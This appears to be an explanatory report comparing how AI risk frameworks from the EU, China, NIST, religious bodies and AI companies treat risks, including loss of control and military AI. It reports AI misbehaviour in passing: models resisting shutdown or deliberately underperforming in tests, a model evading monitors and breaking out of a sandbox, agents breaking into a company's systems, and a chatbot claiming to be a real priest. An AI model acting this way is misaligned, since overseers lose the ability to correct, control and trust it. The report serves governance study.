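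Some of these omissions are easy to defend. The Vatican describes its discussion as "not exhaustive" and wrote it mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, few of whom will ever test AI models for knowledge of chemical weapons.

That defence does not work for risks in religious life, where the intended readers are the people in charge. *Antiqua et Nova* has advice for hospitals and schools, many of which the Church runs, but no section on AI in preaching, confession or pastoral care. In April 2024, Catholic Answers, an American group that explains Church teaching, launched a chatbot in the form of a priest called Father Justin. Users reported that it claimed to be a real priest and offered to hear confessions, and the group stopped presenting it as a priest within days. A parish could cause less visible harm by putting notes about a parishioner's marriage into a commercial chatbot.

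Some religious institutions have separate rules for their own use of AI. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints published principles for its staff in March 2024, including that AI should support and never replace the connection between God and his children. Vatican City issued guidelines in December 2024 with bans on discriminatory uses and subliminal manipulation that resemble those in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. The guidelines apply only inside Vatican City, so they don't cover a parish priest in Ohio or Manila who writes his sermons with a chatbot.

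## Which risks do AI companies' frontier safety policies track, and which are missing?

AI companies identify risks by asking what dangerous things a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with a frontier safety policy.

The three best-known frontier safety policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) are useful comparisons. The closest Chinese equivalent is the framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published with Concordia AI in July 2025.

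| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | AI that speeds up AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Threshold | No threshold | Threshold | Threshold | No threshold |
| OpenAI | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Under study | Dropped in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Lower-level threshold | Exploratory threshold |
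| Meta | Tracked | Tracked | No separate category | Tracked | Not tracked |
| Microsoft | Tracked | Tracked | Tracks "advanced autonomy" | Tracked | Tracked |
| xAI | Tracked | Tracked | No separate category | Tracked | Tracked |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |

The oddest gap is in Anthropic's policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks even though Anthropic's proposal for regulation lists offensive cyber operations among the four risks that lawmakers should put first. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements in separate documents, so the gap doesn't mean that the company ignores cyberattacks.

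### From threshold to safeguard

OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons show how these policies work:

1. **The threshold.** OpenAI describes in advance what a dangerous model could do. A model reaches "High" if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools of 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making one without a person.
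2. **The test.** OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. If the scores pass a level set beforehand, an internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The group can also ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory trials.
3. **The safeguard.** OpenAI may not release a "High" model until it has enough protection against misuse and theft. For a "Critical" model, the protections must also cover development, before any release.

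Google DeepMind adds an "alert threshold" that a model should trigger before it reaches the critical level. If a model reaches that level, staff must write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal body must approve the case before the model is released. The newsletter frontierrisk objects in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

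The safeguards a company applies when a model reaches a risk threshold can also depend on what other developers have released. OpenAI may weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, stay more protective than that competitor, and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can already do.

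Anthropic has loosened the link the most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

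### Risks without a testable threshold

This method works only if a company can specify, before release, which test result should trigger a response. Suppose a company wanted to track the risk that chatbots make people trust each other less. Its engineers could measure how often a model flatters users or invents facts, but they couldn't tell from any score when a society's trust was about to fall. The effect would depend on how millions of people used the product, and it might take years to appear, too late for the company to delay the release.

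A company can remove the threshold for a risk it still considers grave. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked categories to its "research categories", which have no capability thresholds. It explained that it could not fully study the risk outside a classified setting, because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, and that a weapon-maker would also need scarce material and equipment. It also wrote that nuclear risks are probably much more severe than radiological ones.

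OpenAI's other four research categories all concern loss of control. They cover models that act for long periods without direction, copy themselves and resist shutdown, deliberately do badly in tests, or undermine their safeguards. OpenAI considers some of these threats too poorly understood to measure rigorously. The categories still have some effect, because a model that reaches "High" in a tracked category also needs a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions).

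Anthropic made a similar choice about automated research. Its threshold mentions energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, all fields where very fast progress could upset the global balance of power. For now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because AI research is easier to assess.

### How companies choose their risks

OpenAI gives the most explicit criteria. It tracks an ability only if the resulting risk meets all five:

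- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable route from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of the model can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

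Job loss meets more of these criteria than one might expect. Employers could plausibly dismiss office workers because a model does the same work more cheaply. Tests can measure part of this risk. OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations, although no test of a model can predict whether employers will dismiss their staff or give them other work. The harm could also be severe. If two million people each lost $50,000 a year for three years, they would lose $300 billion in total. Arguably, not all of that is damage to the economy, since employers would save much of it. Whether the risk is "net new" is also open to dispute, since machines have always replaced workers, but the tools of 2021 could not have replaced this many office workers.

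Job loss fails the last criterion because dismissals would spread over months or years, and governments could respond with benefits, retraining or taxes. These responses may not work well, but they are still "feasible measures". The criterion makes sense for deciding when to stop a release, since a harm that society can repair later is a weaker reason to stop one now. It also leaves others to address slow harms, whether or not they do so.

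Other companies explain less. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to the events that could cause them. Google attributed its choice of risks to "early research" without describing a formal method. Google DeepMind's current framework still uses that phrase but adds that the company draws on internal lists of risks and outside research. Anthropic's policy covers only the catastrophic risks it "prioritize[s] most", and the company must state in each regular risk report how it chose them.

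### Persuasion and other changes

OpenAI (2023) first tracked four risk categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. In April 2025 it removed persuasion, saying that persuasion risks did not meet its criteria, which require severe harm, and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It pointed to work outside the framework, including a ban on using its products to manipulate political views, investigations of influence campaigns, and support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI content.

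Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that experts were split over the update. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that the old "Critical" level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. He accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but thought this did not excuse OpenAI. His objection is strong because a model that persuasive could talk a laboratory technician into releasing a virus, so it is hard to rule out severe harm. OpenAI has a better case if it means current models, which are less persuasive, but its thresholds exist for models that nobody has built yet.

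Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. Flynn and colleagues wrote that the new threshold put into practice the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people. Google DeepMind still calls the threshold exploratory, and it acknowledges that such harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. OpenAI left the category out for similar reasons, but Google DeepMind concluded instead that the category needed lighter security.

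In May 2026, OpenAI again named manipulation as a risk, this time in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that explains how it meets legal requirements. Manipulation is one of the document's four risks, as in the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI describes three levels of danger for hacking, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, which it prefers to monitor after release rather than test for beforehand. In an accompanying post, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. So no test result for manipulation would lead OpenAI to hold back a model.

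The other changes between versions mostly reflect more attention to autonomous AI:

- Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, because fast automated progress could outrun its ability to evaluate new dangers. At the same time it demoted self-copying from a trigger for stronger safeguards to a prompt for more testing, having decided that the abilities it had first described didn't justify those safeguards.
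- OpenAI separated AI self-improvement from its old autonomy category in 2025 and gave it thresholds of its own.
- Google DeepMind introduced "tracked capability levels" in April 2026 to catch less extreme risks sooner. One applies to models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight.
- Meta added loss of control in 2026, saying that it was broadening the risks it evaluates as models advance.
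- xAI discussed two broad risks, malicious use and loss of control, in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). Six months later it adopted the EU Code's categories, including manipulation.

### Two thresholds crossed in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in an upcoming model, Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

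OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen that test's answers in training, OpenAI built another from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During this second test, Astra also used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a browser's sandbox and took full control of a hardened operating system.

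Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt development of a "Critical" model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August it paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security rules. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back some larger training runs until 28 August. It then trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests, added monitoring that can stop the model mid-task, and limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

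OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The threshold clearly changed how the company worked, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged its own safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also discloses that Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to. Outside evidence supports the rating itself. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that Astra, with its safeguards off, had compromised the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

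On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met a different threshold, the one its policy sets for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI to progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Anthropic based its announcement on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In February, Anthropic (2026) had already written that confidently ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

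A threshold that includes expectations is more cautious than one that requires proof, but it is harder for outsiders to check. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated five days earlier that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster.

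Anthropic describes crossing this threshold as the possible start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", but doing so does not oblige the company to stop. It plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, attempt ambitious security research, and test its models' behaviour systematically. If it heavily redacts a risk report on such a model, it must also give at least one outside reviewer a fuller version and ask for public comments.

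### Laws that require these policies

Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily, but some now have to under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the technology site TensorFeed, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. If they break their own framework, they can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

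New York has passed a comparable law, the RAISE Act. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice to meet their duties on systemic risk must write a safety framework. GovAI notes that lawmakers in all three places built on the companies' voluntary policies.

California's definition of catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. These thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's, but the words "property" and "single incident" exclude the same slow harms as OpenAI's last criterion. The definition would not cover a million separate dismissals, or a hiring model that unfairly rejected people one at a time for ten years.

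The laws may also encourage companies to make two sets of promises. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one document for legal compliance and another for their own plans, which are sometimes more ambitious. If California can penalise a company only for violating the compliance document, the company has a reason to promise less in it.

### What the policies leave out

None of the three main policies has a threshold for discrimination, privacy, job loss, environmental damage or the power of the company itself. OpenAI's criteria explain fairly easily why discrimination and privacy are missing. Discrimination by AI is not "net new", and neither an unfair rejection nor an ordinary leak of personal data causes harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. The cyberattack category might cover a hacker who used a model to steal a country's medical records, but not a model that revealed one patient's illness.

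Frontier safety policies leave out environmental damage because their criteria apply to what a model can do. A data centre uses the same electricity whether its model writes poems or designs viruses, so testing the model's answers can't show how much it uses. The company could get that figure from its electricity meters.

Companies also test for harms outside these policies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how the model handles conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, with stricter rules for users under 18. OpenAI trains the model not to encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age, which is relevant to the lonely chatbot user whom EU law may not protect. The system card mainly compares these results with the previous model's, without the fixed levels that OpenAI uses for weapons and hacking.

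Acceptable use policies cover some of the missing risks, and Anthropic's safety policy refers readers to its Usage Policy for other concerns. Anthropic forbids customers to generate discriminatory content or violate people's privacy, and it requires a qualified person to review certain uses in employment and housing. OpenAI forbids customers to build facial recognition databases without consent, or to automate high-stakes decisions about jobs, credit or housing without human review. Neither company limits how much energy a customer's use may consume, or forbids employers to replace staff with a model, as one would expect when saving labour is a large part of what customers pay for.

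An acceptable use policy cannot address the company's own power, because it binds only customers. Anthropic comes closest to addressing that power in its safety policy. It recommends that developers of models that can automate AI research make a strong case that no insider could use them to cause catastrophe, and it recommends controls on everyone "up to and including the company’s CEO". This is advice to the industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other companies don't. The advice also covers only insiders who cause a catastrophe, not a company that gains lasting influence over an economy by selling a very good product. Google DeepMind considers insider misuse only for weapons, hacking and manipulation, and concludes that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now.

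The policies also omit military use. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) flagged the industry's turn towards it as an emerging source of harm. Anthropic names weapons development as a field where automated research could be dangerous, but none of the three companies has a threshold for selling a model to an army.

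## Which risks appear in only one of the five?

Only five of the sixteen risks in the table below appear in a single family of frameworks. For three of those five, an AI company has set a similar limit for its customers. The other two, the worship of machines and threats to a government's authority, have no similar company limit.

### Sixteen risks in five families

Each cell gives the strongest treatment of the risk in any document of that family. Non-binding advice counts as "coverage" if it tells somebody what to do. "Excluded" means that a document explicitly leaves the risk out of its scope.

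The Chinese column includes both the standards and the government's regulations on generative AI and companion apps. The company column includes only frontier safety policies. An asterisk marks a risk that at least one company addresses elsewhere, such as in an acceptable use policy, a system card or a contract.

| Risk | EU AI Act | China | NIST | Religious documents | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
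| Discrimination | Coverage | Coverage | Coverage | Mention | Silent* |
| CBRN weapons | Coverage | Coverage | Coverage | Silent | Coverage |
| Cyberattacks | Coverage | Coverage | Coverage | Silent | Coverage |
| Loss of control | Coverage | Coverage | Silent | Mention | Coverage |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Mention | Mention | Silent | Silent | Coverage |
| Job loss | Silent | Mention | Mention | Mention | Silent |
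| Environmental damage | Coverage | Mention | Coverage | Mention | Silent |
| AI companies' own power | Silent | Silent | Silent | Mention | Mention |
| Sudden loss of AI supplies | Silent | Mention | Coverage | Silent | Silent |
| Sameness of AI outputs | Silent | Mention | Coverage | Silent | Silent |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Silent | Coverage | Coverage | Mention | Silent* |
| AI in warfare | Excluded | Silent | Silent | Coverage | Silent* |
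| Emotion recognition at work | Coverage | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent* |
| Untargeted face scraping | Coverage | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent* |
| Threats to state authority | Silent | Coverage | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Idolatry | Silent | Silent | Silent | Mention | Silent |

Two of the "silent" cells are debatable. NIST recommends being able to switch a system off, which would help against loss of control, but it never describes a system that resists being switched off. The EU's bans on manipulation could apply to some companion apps, although legislators did not write them to address dependence.

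Judging each family by its strongest document also makes the larger families look more thorough than they are. A single sentence in Anthropic's policy is enough to mark a risk as covered for every AI company, including those that have never written about it.

### The rule for calling a risk unique

A risk is unique if one family mentions or covers it and the other four either exclude it or don't mention it.

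To tell whether a risk appears in only one framework, we need a test for when two passages describe the same risk. Here, they do if the same kind of victim suffers the same kind of injury, even if the wording or the cause differs. A passage about a much wider category doesn't count, because "AI must respect human dignity" would otherwise count as a mention of almost every risk in the table. An exclusion doesn't count either, because legislators can exempt armies from a law without saying that military AI is dangerous.

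### Testing the candidates

**Threats to state authority (China).** China's chatbot standard, GB/T 45654, has eight entries on "core socialist values". Several, such as violence and ethnic hatred, also appear in NIST's list under violent or hateful content. Others, such as inciting subversion of state power and damaging the country's image, appear only in the Chinese standard.

The nearest European idea is harm to democratic processes, which recital 110 of the EU AI Act names. The victims of that harm are voters, who lose a fair chance to choose their government. If a chatbot accurately describes the bribes that a minister took, voters benefit but the government looks worse. The same answer could therefore help the people the EU wants to protect and count as a failure in China. Because the two risks differ, the Chinese one appears in only one of the five frameworks.

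**Idolatry (religious documents).** This is the clearest case of a risk that appears in only one of the five. TC260 and NIST both warn that people may grow attached to machines, but their concern is the user's wellbeing rather than the user's duty to God. Rabbi Nevins's question about whether a machine may do forbidden work on the Sabbath is also unique to the religious documents, for the same reason. A secular regulator could hardly adopt either risk without taking a view on what God requires.

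**Emotion recognition at work and untargeted face scraping (EU).** These risks count as unique to the EU framework only because the company column leaves out acceptable use policies. The Vatican objects to automated surveillance of workers in general but doesn't single out emotion recognition. TC260 lists the unlawful collection of personal information, a much broader category than face scraping.

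But OpenAI's usage policies specifically forbid both practices. Their rule on inferring emotions covers the same settings as Article 5 of the EU AI Act (work and education) and makes the same exceptions (medical and safety reasons), so OpenAI probably took it from the Act. Of the five frameworks, only the EU's covers these two risks, but other rules that developers have to follow in practice cover them too.

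**Sameness of AI outputs (NIST).** NIST is the only one of the institutions to put "homogenization" in the title of a risk. It gives training AI on AI-generated data as one cause. For example, if a developer trains each new version of a recipe chatbot partly on recipes the last one wrote, common dishes become more common, and a soup cooked in only three villages eventually disappears from its output.

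TC260 also describes sameness, in an entry on the defects of synthetic data (training data generated by AI). TC260 warns that such data can pull a model away from the real distribution and make it lose "long-tail" information, meaning rare cases like the soup. The entry is mainly about the model's performance, but the user's loss is the same. Sameness therefore appears in more than one of the five frameworks, though TC260 gives it only a sentence.

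**AI that speeds up AI research** is not a risk found only in the company frameworks. TC260 warns of recursive self-improvement in its 2026 preface, and recital 110 of the EU AI Act mentions models that train other models. METR's (2025) template for safety policies, drawn mainly from the EU's Code of Practice, lists AI self-improvement under loss of control.

The companies differ from the others in that three of them have a threshold for this risk. Flynn and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind now also requires a safety review before large internal deployments of models that reach its research thresholds. By contrast, most of the EU AI Act applies only once a model is released.

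**Foreign export controls (China).** Only TC260 accuses other countries of cutting off chips and software, but NIST covers the same underlying risk. It advises organisations to look for contract terms that would let a supplier arbitrarily withdraw a critical AI service. A hospital that loses its diagnostic software overnight suffers the same harm whether a foreign government or a supplier is responsible. Wen Yuheng, interviewed by China Daily, says that TC260 also wants stronger management of supply chain safety, which is less specific than NIST's advice to check contracts.

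### How finely to cut the categories

Which risks count as unique depends on how broad the categories are. Under the MIT taxonomy's 24 subdomains, the EU's two unique risks, face scraping and emotion recognition, stop being unique because they fall under privacy loss or surveillance. Very narrow categories would give almost every framework more unique risks. For example, GB/T 45654 lists discrimination by region and by occupation separately, so anyone who wanted to show that China covers risks the others miss could count each one.

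GB/T 45654, for example, lists harm to a person's honour separately from harm to reputation, while the other four families have no heading for honour. The distinction comes from Chinese civil law, where the right to honour protects titles and awards in particular. If a chatbot falsely told users that a firefighter bought her medal for bravery, a Chinese scorer could file the answer under honour.

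But a lawyer almost anywhere else would call it defamation, and the firefighter would still complain that people now believe something false and shameful about her. OpenAI forbids its customers to use its products for defamation, and a false answer about her would also fall under "confabulation" on NIST's list. Honour is therefore a separate heading in only one of the five, but OpenAI and NIST cover the same harm under other names.

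Idolatry and threats to state authority are clearer examples of risks that appear in only one framework, because neither fits into a broader category in the MIT taxonomy. They are also the two that other institutions are least likely to consider risks.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

In late December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on AI that behaves like a person. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance, from controlling online content to addressing wider social risks such as addiction and psychological harm. Carnegie thought much would depend on whether the rules covered only companion apps or virtually all chatbots.

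The final version is narrower than the second reading. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* reports that the regulator and four other government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, published it on 10 April 2026. It took effect on 15 July. It applies to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction", and Xinhua (2026) reported that it excludes customer service, work assistance, education and scientific research. Developers of general chatbots will still find this boundary hard to apply, because the same person may ask a chatbot for both a spreadsheet formula and comfort.

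The main duties, as Just Security describes them, are unusually specific:

- Providers may not cater to users excessively in ways that cause emotional dependence or addiction, or that damage their real relationships.
- They may not use emotional manipulation to push users into decisions against their own interests.
- They must tell every user directly that they are talking to an AI.
- After two hours of continuous use, they must remind the user to take a break, whatever the user's age.
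- They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to a child under 14.
- They must build a mode for minors with time limits, reminders of reality and alerts to guardians.

Providers must also detect emotional distress and step in when a user is in crisis, according to Xinhua. Around the same time, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's largest AI services, announced that they were suspending AI agent features. The timing suggests that companies took the rules seriously.

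The two-hour reminder is the easiest duty to check, because an inspector can time it. There is no similar way to check a ban on "excessively catering" to users. But the reminder is probably also one of the easiest duties to get round. A user who takes a short break after an hour and fifty minutes may never see it, even if she chats for that long four times a day, and a user who does see it can ignore it.

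The clause on real relationships covers more cases because it doesn't require deception. It could protect the widower who gives up his friends for an honest chatbot, if the chatbot catered to him excessively and his friendships suffered as a result. An official would still have to decide how much catering is excessive, and whether the chatbot caused him to lose his friends or only filled his time after they had gone.

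The Chinese rule is closer here to the Vatican's position than to any other government's text, because both treat damage to a person's relationships as a harm in itself. But the Vatican thinks a simulated friend is a poor substitute for a real one however well the developer designs it, while the Chinese authorities let an adult have a virtual girlfriend as long as its developer follows the rules.

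The regulator also has a motive that the Vatican lacks. Chen (2026), in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, reports that the regulator's aims include safeguarding national security. One plausible explanation is that a companion app in which millions of lonely people confide holds very sensitive information and could also influence what they think.

The other three framework families would protect the widower less. NIST's suggestions on emotional entanglement are voluntary, and OpenAI's frontier safety policy sets no threshold for dependence, so no test result for dependence would trigger its safeguards.

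In the EU, the obvious alternative to the AI Act is the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms and search engines to assess the harm they do to users. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) explains that this law doesn't cover companion apps because it applies to services that distribute or retrieve content, while a companion chatbot generates its own in a private conversation. A large social network has duties if a user posts a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm there, but the Commission has nothing to enforce under the Act if the chatbot sends the same words privately to a teenager.

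Of the five families, then, only the Chinese one has binding rules written for this harm.

### AI in warfare

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American forces struck a school in the Iranian town of Minab. The strike killed at least 175 people, most of them schoolgirls, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

AI's role is disputed. In the spring, the Centre wrote that investigations pointed to human failure rather than AI. By then, the Pentagon had confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in Iran, and more than 120 members of Congress had demanded to know whether these had helped to select targets. In November, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir makes Maven, the AI-enabled targeting system that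 US forces used. The company says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If an officer approves a target from an old list because the software put it near the top, that is both a human failure and over-reliance on AI. Nobody outside the Pentagon can yet tell whether this is what happened.

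The EU AI Act would not have applied to a strike like this even if a European army had carried it out. The Centre argues that the Act's exclusion combines two different problems. One is national security at home, including surveillance. France, with support from Italy and Sweden, pushed to widen this part of the exclusion so that the Act would not cover AI surveillance in public places whenever a government invoked national security. This already matters in practice, because Europol, French intelligence and German state police forces use Palantir's Gotham software.

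The other problem is armed conflict, which the legislators left to international humanitarian law and the member states. Humanitarian law applies to AI, but the Centre points out that it has no provisions written for algorithmic decisions in combat. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, and EU members are using it.

Attempts to write new international rules on military AI have lost support. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. About 60 had backed the equivalent document in 2024. The European Parliament has twice called for a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, but no binding rules have resulted.

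Neither TC260 nor NIST covers the subject, although China's diplomats raise it at the United Nations. An American targeting unit could choose to apply NIST's process, and a test of whether its map data were up to date would fit well under "measure", but the framework does not require the unit to apply it.

Religious documents are therefore the only family that treats AI in warfare as a risk and proposes a remedy. AI in warfare is thus a unique risk under the rule above, although every government in the comparison knows about it and several are using the technology. Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas* points out that Catholic teaching on AI now has the authority of an encyclical. The religious texts do not all agree, since the Southern Baptists' policy arm accepts AI in lethal action under human oversight.

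A ban on autonomous weapons might not have protected the school. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). If so, the system was not autonomous in the sense the proposed ban requires. Pope Leo's wider demand, that people keep effective control over the use of force, fits the case better. Newsweek reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Even with many officers working in parallel, they may not have been able to check each target closely. In the MIT taxonomy, this kind of failure belongs under overreliance, a risk that NIST describes at length for chatbots and office software.

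The frontier safety policies have no threshold for military use, but Anthropic tried to set limits through its contract with the Pentagon. According to the Centre, these limits ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans at home. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted access. When Anthropic refused, the government labelled it a "supply chain risk", a term it had previously used only for companies linked to hostile foreign states. A federal judge blocked the label on the grounds that it was retaliation for protected speech. The Centre concludes that the most important questions about military AI are being settled through contract clauses and in American courts rather than by legislatures.

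A company also can't easily tell whether a military customer is keeping to its contract if it can't see what the customer does with its model. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the Minab strike, and Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in it. If an officer approved the target, the strike would not have crossed either of Anthropic's two lines anyway.

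### Risks that have spread

Loss of control would probably have passed the test for uniqueness in 2023, when AI companies had the subject almost to themselves. Four of the five families now at least mention it:

| Family | First took it up | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 2023, when OpenAI tracked "model autonomy" | Google DeepMind added agents that are hard to control in 2025; Meta added the category in 2026 |
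| EU | 2024, in recital 110 of the AI Act | One of four risks that signatories of the Code of Practice must assess, from 2025 |
| China | September 2024, in version 1.0 of TC260's framework | A governance principle in 2025; reported incidents in 2026 |
| Religious documents | January 2025, in a paragraph of *Antiqua et Nova* | Pope Leo's remarks on systems that people cannot control, October 2026 |
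| NIST | Not yet | |

Changes in China's framework are the easiest to follow because TC260 has published a version every year. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) had only two classes of risk, inherent and application, and it listed uncontrollable AI under application. In version 3.0, TC260 calls for research into commonly accepted rules for "catastrophic risks" (in translation) from AI.

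The families do not all address quite the same risk. Google DeepMind is concerned about agents whose aims differ from their developers' and which become difficult to control. The Vatican worries that AI may stop serving human purposes as it learns more independently, which could happen even if no model resists anyone. Both count as the same risk under the rule because people lose the ability to direct a machine in each case, but an engineer could test only for Google DeepMind's version.

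Emotional dependence entered the frameworks about as quickly, but in a different order. NIST named emotional entanglement in July 2024, the Vatican wrote about simulated companionship in January 2025, and TC260 included dependence on chatbots in version 2.0 of its framework that September. China's binding rules followed within a year. The companies were not first this time, and their frontier safety policies still omit it.

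Harmful manipulation has been covered less consistently. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025, then named manipulation again in 2026 in its document on legal compliance. It might not have done so without the EU's Code, which makes covering manipulation compulsory.

NIST could cover loss of control when it revises its 2023 framework, but the White House's instruction for that revision lists three subjects to remove and none to add.

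## What do counts across hundreds of policy documents find missing?

A close reading of five families of frameworks shows how they differ, but not whether a gap is typical of AI policy in general. Several research groups have looked for typical gaps by counting the risks mentioned in dozens or hundreds of documents. Security flaws and privacy come up often, while harm to workers, concentrated power, environmental damage and accidents between AI agents come up rarely. The documents that do mention these rarer risks seldom prescribe any action.

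### Sorting 24 policies by hand

The oldest of these counts, in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It compared eight government policies with 16 company policies. The government policies were the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), five Chinese documents, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The company policies came from nine developers, including OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Baidu.

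The researchers had no ready-made list, so they read every line, wrote down each risk a document named, and merged risks that differed only in wording. For example, OpenAI forbade tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified person, while Google forbade the unlicensed practice of any profession. The researchers put both rules under "advice in heavily regulated industries". Only Google named accounting, so they gave it a separate entry. The finished list has 314 detailed risks, grouped into 45 mid-level categories, 16 broader ones and four at the top. The researchers avoided language models throughout, because a model's output might have included risks that were not in the documents.

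The total of 314 risks depends heavily on how finely the list divides two subjects. It pairs every kind of discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as age or caste, which produces 60 entries. It divides privacy in a similar way, which produces 72. Together, the two subjects account for 132 of the 314 risks, or 42%. By contrast, none of the 16 broader categories is about the environment or loss of control, so a reader who relied on those categories would not notice that a policy omitted either.

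The EU's rules and China's each matched 23 of the 45 middle-level categories. For the United States, Zeng and colleagues give 20 categories in one place and 16 in another. They also write that the three jurisdictions share seven categories, then list ten. These errors don't affect the main findings much, but they show that people also make mistakes when they read carefully.

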